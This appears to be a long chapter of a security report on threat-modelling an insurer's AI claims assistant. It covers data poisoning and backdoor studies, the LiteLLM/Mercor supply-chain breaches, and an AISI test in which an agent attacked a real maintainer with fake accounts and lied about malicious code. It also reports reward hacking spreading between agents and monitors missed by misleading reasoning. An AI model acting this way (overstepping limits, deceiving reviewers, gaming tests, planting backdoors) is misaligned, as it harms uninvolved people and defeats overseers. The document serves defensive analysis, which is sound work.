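Developers pretrain language models largely on text from the web, so anyone who can publish a page is a potential data supplier. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two practical ways to exploit this. In one, an attacker targets a dataset that is only a list of web addresses, buys a listed domain whose registration has lapsed, and replaces the pictures before the next developer downloads them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the cost as about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists.

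The second method is to edit Wikipedia shortly before someone takes the copy that developers use. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but the copy will still contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the altered text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

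Research on pretraining had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million poisoned tokens. Under this assumption, an attacker would have to write more as datasets grew, so large models seemed safer.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three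 times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from a real document, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

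With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, yet the attack still worked. If the attacker had needed to control 0.1% of the data, as was previously assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

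Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when each training step contained more of them, perhaps because the model then had fewer separate chances to learn.

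These results have several limits. The largest model was small by current standards, and both behaviours were simple. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. When the researchers then trained the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared. They say they have not shown an attack that survives realistic later training. The study also began with the poison already in the dataset, so it did not measure how easily an attacker could get it there.

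### Whether the count applies to fine-tuning

At the insurer, 250 examples would be 0.125% of the 200,000 used for fine-tuning and 0.625% of the vendor's 40,000. Most of the older papers in the survey that Grosse and colleagues used assumed 10–30%, which would be 20,000 to 60,000 examples here. Only the vendor as a whole could tamper with even 20,000, but a single labeller could reach 250 by falsifying about one label in six.

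But 250 is a result for pretraining, and it doesn't carry over to fine-tuning as a number. Souly and colleagues ran separate fine-tuning experiments, in which tens of examples were often enough. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The amount of clean data made little difference. They fitted the results with

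$$S = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $S$ is the share of triggered requests that the model answers, $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 200,000. The second figure goes beyond the sizes they tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

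The count also varies with the model and the settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German with 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another test, changing how strongly the model adjusted to each example lowered the threshold from 90 to 20. In Sanderson, Wang and colleagues' *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate of over 90% before any later training.

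With a different kind of poison, by contrast, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that seemed to show the preference and trained other models on the rest, but those models still picked it up. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 in 10,000. A plausible reason is that each example carries only a weak signal, which clean data can outweigh, while an obvious trigger gives the model a clear rule to learn.

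The repair-shop backdoor is more like Souly and colleagues' attacks, because it has a distinct trigger and a simple response. The insurer should therefore plan for an attacker who needs between 30 and a few hundred examples. About 40 documents name the shop, which is near the bottom of that range, so importing only the labels makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Later work on more harmful backdoors

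*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The poisoned models in that result produced gibberish, which is easy to trigger and notice.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor closer to theft, meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer.

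The backdoor survived the clean training. With the most effective design, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The trigger was any folder path containing a certain company's name, so the victim's own files could set it off. The repair shop's name would work the same way, because it appears naturally on the shop's invoices.

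The poisoned documents also looked ordinary. The attack worked much better with prose that stated the rule as a fact, such as a note about a software fix, than with sample conversations that showed an agent obeying it. With the conversations, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was only 3.2%.

Small amounts of poison were much less effective, though the researchers tested them with a trigger made of rare characters, which was weaker to begin with. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but the documents were shorter, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar (about 500,000 tokens against 420,000). A few hundred documents may therefore not be enough to plant every behaviour an attacker wants. But an attacker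 who can reach thousands of machines may not need a high success rate.

The insurer's model supplier could therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Even if the supplier's staff were honest and its later training was clean, poisoned data might have entered from the web years earlier.

### Mercor and LiteLLM

The clearest recent case of a compromised data supplier began in March 2026, when attackers took over Trivy, a scanner that many software projects use to look for vulnerabilities. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March and another company's software three days later.

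LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages. The versions were online for about 40 minutes. They searched each computer they were installed on for passwords and access keys, then sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The malicious code was never in the GitHub source code, so customers could not have found it there.

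In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. One known victim was Mercor, which pays specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

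Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The company's statement of 25 June (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

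These accounts describe theft and exposure, and none reports that anyone altered training data. Mercor's two statements don't mention a check for altered data, so they don't rule it out. An intruder with six days inside a data company might have been able to change files as well as copy them, depending on which passwords he had. A customer could find out whether its own data was altered by comparing the files with copies made before 24 March, and by relabelling a sample of anything that arrived during those six days.

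Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), but it is unclear whether that work resumed. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. But according to the July headline of Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both could be true if Mercor didn't count Meta as a frontier lab, but neither account explains the difference.

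LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes how the company had accidentally published a master key in May. It removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it to take control of the project's code repositories. A malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen passwords on Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to.

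The careless employee who published the key in May thus helped create the compromised supplier of October. In March, running LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) was reasonable advice, because customers who did so were safe. That advice no longer held in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's own release system also sent the malicious version to its container registries.

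### Model hubs and code libraries

A download from a model hub such as Hugging Face usually includes more than the weights. It may also contain a settings file, a template that turns a user's question into a prompt, and a script that tidies up the answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid a condition in the script and the settings file that changed the model's answers only when the two matched. The weights stayed the same, so a signature on them would still have been valid. The method worked on fifteen language and vision models.

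Their attacker could change only what happened to an answer after the model produced it. That would be enough at the insurer, because a script can turn "reject" into "approve" without a backdoor in the model. The insurer should therefore record fingerprints of every file it downloads with the model and have an engineer read the scripts.

Code libraries are more dangerous in one respect, because they usually run with all the permissions of the program that loads them. Arif and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which a malicious package that PyTorch depended on stole access keys. The simplest defence is to fix the exact version and fingerprint of every library and to wait a few days before accepting a new version. A one-week delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, since PyPI removed them within hours. Urgent security fixes would have to go through the emergency route instead.

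### Comparing the controls

The entries in this table are judgements about the insurer's vendor. Experiments support some of them, but none of the studies above measured how well relabelling or contract terms work.

| Control | Malicious vendor | Compromised vendor | Dishonest annotator | Negligent vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records of origin | Little use, as the vendor can sign false labels | Reveal changes made after signing | Identify him once someone finds a false label | Reveal subcontractors, if the records are honest |
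| Relabelling a random sample | Finds some false labels | Finds some false labels | Finds some false labels | Works well |
| Two vendors labelling the same documents | Works unless they collude | Works unless both use the same compromised tool | Works well | Works unless both rely on the same chatbot |
| Contract terms | Some deterrence | Earlier warning | Little use | Set a standard and a penalty |
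| Tests for backdoors | Work if the tester guesses the trigger | The same | The same | Little use, as there is no trigger |

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, urges organisations to vet their data sources and keep checking where data came from. A useful record would show who made each label, when and with what software, along with any later changes. The vendor should send the insurer a signed copy every day. If an intruder gets in on Friday and alters Monday's labels, they will no longer match the insurer's copy, which he can't reach.

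Relabelling is the most direct check on labels that were false from the start. If $k$ of the 40,000 labels are false and the insurer relabels $m$ documents chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{40{,}000}\right)^{m}$$

With 250 false labels, a sample of 480 gives the insurer a 95% chance of finding at least one. With only 50, it needs to check about 2,400 labels for the same chance, which would take 120 hours at three minutes each. Even then, it could mistake a malicious label for an honest error. If honest labellers make mistakes 3% of the time, the larger sample will contain about 72 innocent errors and three malicious ones. The insurer should group the errors by labeller and by repair shop, because innocent errors are less likely than malicious ones to favour the same shop.

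Automatic filters can help with obvious triggers. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a filter that looked for unusual word frequencies removed every example of a standard backdoor that used an invented word. But that filter and a language-model judge each caught less than 6% of the researchers' own, subtler poison, even when they gave the judge a description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer with another model didn't reliably remove the poison's effect either.

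It is better to have two vendors label some of the same documents, without telling them which, than to give each vendor half. A vendor with 20,000 documents still has far more than a backdoor seems to need. If 4,000 documents overlap and the vendors disagree on all four that mention the same repair shop, the disagreement would be worth investigating.

Developers who train in several stages can also use a different supplier for each. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training, in which a model learns which answers people prefer, almost completely disabled a backdoor from the earlier fine-tuning stage. But when they poisoned both stages, the effects reinforced each other. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and no more than 1% of the preference data brought the backdoor's success rate close to 100%. With another training method, neither poison had much effect alone, but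 the two worked together.

Separate suppliers are therefore valuable only if they are independent of each other. A single intruder could reach two vendors that hire the same subcontractor or install the same version of LiteLLM. Sharing a testing firm can create the same problem. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) reports that incidents at three competing developers involved one outside tester. The insurer should ask each supplier for a list of its own suppliers and look for names that appear on more than one list.

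A contract can require that list, give the right to inspect records, and set a deadline for reporting a break-in. Mercor sent individual notices to the affected experts nearly three months after the intrusion, although it says it kept in regular contact with customers throughout. The insurer would want to hear about a break-in within a day or two, before it trains on the next batch. A contract won't stop a thief who isn't a party to it, and a low-paid labeller may have little to lose by breaking one.

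Tests for backdoors come last, after everyone else has had a chance to tamper with the data. Ordinary performance tests don't reveal backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. Draganov and colleagues had more success asking models directly about their favourites. The answers looked suspicious in every test of a model with a constant preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model, and the method did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

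The insurer has an advantage over a general tester because it can ask who would profit from a backdoor. It could take 500 claims that the assistant rejects, insert the names of 300 repair shops into each, one at a time, and see whether any name changes the decision. That would take 150,000 queries, which would cost 1,500 euros at one cent each. The test would miss a trigger that isn't a shop's name, so the insurer would still need the payment limit and finance's running totals for each shop.

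## Adding AI agents that act against instructions

The repair-shop backdoor works only if someone plants it, but the insurer's assistant could also approve a payment it shouldn't when nobody has tampered with its data, its prompt or the documents it reads. The assistant is an AI agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task. The access table listed this kind of agent as having "no role".

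### Target, tool or source of harm

The usual schemes put the attacker on one side and the system on the other, but an agent can be on either side.

An AI agent is a target when an outsider wants something it holds. Pirch and colleagues point out that agents need passwords, access keys and local files to act for their users, which makes them attractive to thieves. An agent is a tool when an outsider gets it to act for him, as the customer with the hidden instruction does. It is the source of harm when it exceeds its limits while working on its assigned task, with no outsider involved. This last case differs from that of the agents that did damage under a careless request, because a better-worded request might not have prevented the harm.

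| The assistant as | Example at the insurer | What the threat model has to describe | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A thief logs in to the assistant's account to copy customers' files | The thief, and the files and passwords within the assistant's reach | Fewer files within reach, passwords that soon expire |
| Tool | A customer's invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant pays him | The customer, and everything the assistant can do | Access to one customer's file at a time |
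| Source of harm | A claim lacks a required document, and the assistant approves it anyway | The task, its limits, and anything that makes it hard to finish within them | A payment system that checks for the document itself |

The last row has no attacker whose goal and knowledge an analyst could describe, so an analyst will probably leave a form blank if it has fields only for those.

Some controls work under all three readings. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, whose every request must go through software that can refuse it. The four agents they studied fell short of this because they enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the software that processed incoming text. Part of the agents' safety guidance was written instructions to the model, which later text could override.

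### The July 2026 test

The best-documented case of an agent as the source of harm comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its staff set agents a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. They deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

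In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to press him to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer warned the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back.

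The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. It said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

The test conditions were unusual, so nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models with safety training didn't need that instruction. Some task descriptions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. But that doesn't explain every case, because Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. It used the internet connection AISI had given it and did not break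 out of its test environment.

### What changed the attack rate

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published AISI's account of why this happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its actions.

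The added facts changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its actions. It continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 facts in place, counting preparation of a further step as continuing. When the researchers stopped and asked it about the attack, about four added facts were enough for it to reply, more often than not, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person.

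An explicit section headed "do not attack" worked much better, cutting the number to three of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The team notes that such an instruction would normally go in the prompt rather than a summary, so the result may not carry over exactly.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 arguments for this that they considered plainly invalid. The most common, in 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was simulated, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers have one. All 15 favoured continuing the attack. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

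To see whether other models behave the same way, the team built 100 simulated exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
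| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored zero. GPT-5.5's score is weak evidence of restraint, because it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, it described the tool results as fabricated in its reasoning.

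The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but the newer models considered this far more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may partly explain the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. The insurer can't determine the cause either, so it shouldn't relax a control just because a new model has scored 0%.

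### The case against calling a model an attacker

There are good arguments against listing Mythos 5 as an attacker. "Attacker" suggests hostile intent, but according to AISI, the agent was trying to complete the exercise it had been set. The word can also shift blame from the people who opened the internet connection, wrote a faulty task and switched off the filters. And an analyst who pictures a malicious agent may spend the budget on possible secret schemes and never check whether the agent's daily tasks can be done within the rules.

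The agent doesn't fit the category of faulty equipment either. Mythos 5 changed its approach in response to the people who were stopping it, whereas a failing disk doesn't respond to a reviewer's objection by opening another account. Defences designed for accidents tend to fail against an agent that adapts in this way.

An analyst can accept both points by calling the agent a source of harm, leaving its intent unspecified, and assuming that it may try another route when a control blocks the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly includes a threat model for misalignment, where a model doesn't reliably act as its developers intend, and separately assesses the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model.

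### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found the accounts and files it had left behind and used them. Most threat models don't cover this because they describe a single agent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on a milder kind of misconduct. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. The agents ran on six leading models and had to solve programming problems with one wrong test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid forbade them to write code aimed at the test and told them to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass.

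When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the rate among agents who then saw them in the file was lower, but still 34%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat and 64 were planted to be honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

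That comparison is less controlled than the experiments with a planted file, because the planted cheater was the only cheating neighbour assigned to agents. Agents in later rounds, for example, had more cheating neighbours but could also see more failed honest attempts, and another of Vaid's experiments found that failed attempts alone raise cheating. The spread of cheating also depended on the task. A third of the network agents worked on a second problem, and none of them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat either, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

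Still, the experiments undermine the common shortcut of testing one agent and multiplying its failure rate by the number of agents. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted. At a failure rate of 2%, about four of them would cheat, but on the first problem, about 57 were cheating by the last round in networks where the honest agents stayed silent.

The shortcut treats the failure rate as a fixed property of the model, but the rate partly depends on what other agents have done and what the system has approved. A threat model for several agents should therefore state which other agents' work each agent can read, who marks that work as approved, and how someone can withdraw the approval. The 36 pairs made from the insurer's nine rows did not include the assistant paired with another copy of itself.

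The timing of warnings also matters. When honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

### Treating a model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat AI models as insider risks. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his seven rules, which include having a way to stop a model in an emergency. A week later, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) described Microsoft's own controls for rogue agents. Nadella repeated the idea in Sydney in November, arguing that every agent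 needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

Limited permissions carry over best, because they work whatever the reason for the misconduct. As a comparison, Neely notes that no bank would let an analyst sign for its treasury account merely because he is brilliant.

A log of an agent's actions is as useful as a log of an engineer's, and unusual network traffic alerted AISI on 28 July. A log of the agent's reasoning is less reliable. In September, Anthropic reported on four earlier incidents in which a misconfigured exercise had connected Claude models to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an automated monitor would probably have missed one of them, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

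An organization can also stop an agent, as it can a person, and software is easier to stop. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and AISI then had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there.

Managers look for employees with motives such as debt or a grudge, but AI agents have no such motives. It is more useful to look for tasks that an agent can't finish within its limits.

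Deterrence is also a poor fit, since an agent has no job, savings or liberty to lose. Text about punishment can have some effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Copying was still common, and the penalty may have contributed little to the drop because the same line also reported the reversal.

The largest difference is that a company may run many identical copies. Two-person approval helps because two engineers are unlikely to go wrong together. If each of two approvers fails with probability $p$, and $\rho$ measures how far their failures coincide (0 for independent, 1 for always together), then both fail with probability

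$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 0.01% for independent approvers and about 0.5%, or 50 times as high, if $\rho$ is 0.5. Copies of one model may have a high $\rho$, but the evidence is mixed. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and still rejected nearly every cheat. Mythos 5 similarly gave better answers about the attack than its conduct suggested. A copy that only has to judge an action may do better than one trying to finish a task, if it has the relevant facts.

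AISI could return Mythos 5 to the same moment hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which an employer cannot do with an engineer.

### The insurer's payment limit

If finance controls the 500-euro limit so that engineers can't change it, the assistant can't raise it either. The limit should also apply to each claim rather than each payment. Otherwise, an assistant could settle a 1,400-euro repair bill in three payments, each under the limit.

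A limit per claim doesn't limit how many claims the assistant's copies can wrongly approve. Suppose the insurer receives 600 claims a day and 5% of them lack a required document. If 300 handlers shared the work equally, a handler who ignored the rule would wrongly approve one claim every ten days. If the assistant handles all the claims and every copy ignores the rule, it will wrongly approve 30 claims a day and could pay out 15,000 euros daily.

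Finance could also cap the daily total. If the assistant properly pays 400 claims a day at an average of 150 euros, the normal total is 60,000 euros. A cap of 75,000 euros would leave room for busy days, but also for all 30 false payments. The cap protects against much larger failures, so finance needs to check a sample of payments to catch this one. If somebody examines 20 of the day's 430 payments at random, the chance of finding at least one false payment is about 77%, rising to about 95% over two days. Because payments are delayed overnight, the insurer could then cancel that day's payments before the money leaves.

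The assistant should be able to refer claims it can't settle to a handler, and the insurer shouldn't count these referrals against it in any performance measure. That alone won't be enough, because many of Vaid's agents cheated even though they could report that a task was impossible. The insurer should also keep each copy's decisions out of the files that other copies read until a person has checked them, because the word "paid" in those files could have the same effect as "accepted" had in Vaid's experiments.

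Before each new version of the agent goes live, the insurer can test it on 300 claims that it can't properly approve, first with clean files and then with files in which another copy has taken a shortcut and been paid. If the agent approves none of them, its failure rate on such claims is probably below 1%, unless it recognised the test.

Finance should also have a switch that cuts off every copy's access to the payment system at once. Using it would give each handler only two more claims to settle that day, so the insurer can test it on a normal working day.

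## Writing the fuller attacker typology and testing it

The insurer now has separate tables for its engineers, claims staff, suppliers and assistant. To decide where to spend its money, it needs to compare them in a single list. Several organisations have published lists it could start from.

### What the published lists classify

In 2007, the chip maker Intel published a list of attackers that already included careless staff. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes 22 "threat agents", although its tables name only 21. They range from government spies and organised criminals to a "reckless" employee who knowingly takes shortcuts and an "untrained" one who makes mistakes. Eight have inside access. Intel defines each agent by eight attributes: intent, access, the outcome it seeks, the legal and ethical limits it respects, resources, skill, objective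 (to copy, destroy, damage or take something) and how far it tries to hide.

Intel's library classifies actors, so it is the closest of these lists to an attacker typology. It includes a vendor who seeks inside information and an "information partner" who fails to protect data the company has shared. But it puts current and former employees under one "disgruntled" type and has no separate type for a thief using an honest employee's account. It is also too old to include AI agents.

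Intel at first left motivation out of its library because it thought the defence would be the same whether someone attacked for fame or for money. The same reasoning could defend the usual machine-learning taxonomies, which describe what attackers can do and seldom who they are. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that Intel changed its mind after using the library to plan defences. For example, a company can offer counselling to a disgruntled employee before he does any harm. Motivation also affects how long an attack lasts, since a spy who acts from conviction may work quietly for years, while a vandal soon loses interest. The library now has ten motivations, including accident and coercion. This is one company's account of its own practice, but Intel had tried both approaches.

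The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to prevent the theft of model weights, and sorted attackers into five levels by capacity. The lowest level is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The highest is about 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion. The third level covers ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, but it also covers insiders, who have much less money but much more access.

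*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five levels and notes that the two groups in this pairing cost about the same to defend against, although the measures only partly overlap. Pairing them is merging, and the way RAND scored attacks adds to the problem. Each score describes whichever actor in a level is best at that attack. The third level's scores therefore combine a crime syndicate's hacking skills with an engineer's access, which describes a syndicate that has recruited an engineer better than it describes either alone.

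The levels still suit their purpose of helping AI companies and governments discuss how much security a model needs. They are less useful to the insurer, because RAND deliberately considered only theft of weights and left out poisoning. An analyst who relied on them would have no reason to think about the repair-shop backdoor.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which classifies what attackers do. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and introduced a rating for the amount of evidence that a technique works.

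Leaving actors out of such a list makes sense because many kinds of attacker can use the same technique, and an alarm that detects it will go off whoever is responsible. MITRE's list for conventional computer attacks, ATT&CK, covers hacker groups and their campaigns as well as techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October version added techniques that target or use AI. The insurer won't find a row for a careless clerk in either list.

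OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes two top-ten lists for AI, and both classify risks and weaknesses. The list for language-model applications starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The list for agents dates from December 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the application list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agent list covers it as an actor.

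The entry closest to a type of attacker is "Rogue Agents", on the second list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the Replit agent's deletion of a live database as an example. The same incident would also fit "excessive agency", because Replit had given the agent the power to delete live data. This overlap is fine in a list of weaknesses, since one incident can expose several of them, but it means the insurer can't simply turn the entries into rows.

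### Eight fields and the attackers they separate

The insurer can use the eight fields below, which combine parts of these lists with the usual dimensions. They are not an established standard. Each field distinguishes between attackers who would otherwise look alike but call for different defences.

| Field | What it records | Two attackers it separates | Why the defence differs |
|---|---|---|---|
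| Role | Position towards the system | A claims handler and a vendor's labeller, both falsifying training labels | The insurer has the handler's login records but depends on the vendor for the labeller's |
| Intent | Malicious, coerced or compromised, careless, or none | A handler who sells a customer's file and one who pastes it into a chatbot | Providing an approved chatbot helps only with the second |
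| Authority | What the organisation currently permits | An engineer, and a former engineer whose account still works | The first needs a second approver, while closing the account stops the other |
| Access | What the software lets the party read or change | A labeller who can change labels and a vendor's engineer who can also edit documents | Keeping the original documents stops the engineer adding a trigger, but not the labeller falsifying labels |
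| Knowledge | What the party knows of the system | An ordinary customer with a false claim, and a former engineer with the same claim | The insurer can change the checks that the engineer knew about |
| Stage | When the party acts | A shop owner who hides an instruction in today's invoice, and one who bribes a labeller before training | Limiting the assistant to one customer's file helps with the first, and relabelling a sample with the second |
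| Persistence | How long the party keeps trying, and whether it changes its approach | A customer who tries one false invoice, and a gang that sends 200 versions | Comparing rejected claims with one another reveals only the gang |
| Resources | Money, people and skill | A lone shop owner, and a criminal group that can bribe two engineers | Two-person approval fails against the group, so finance has to control the payment limit |

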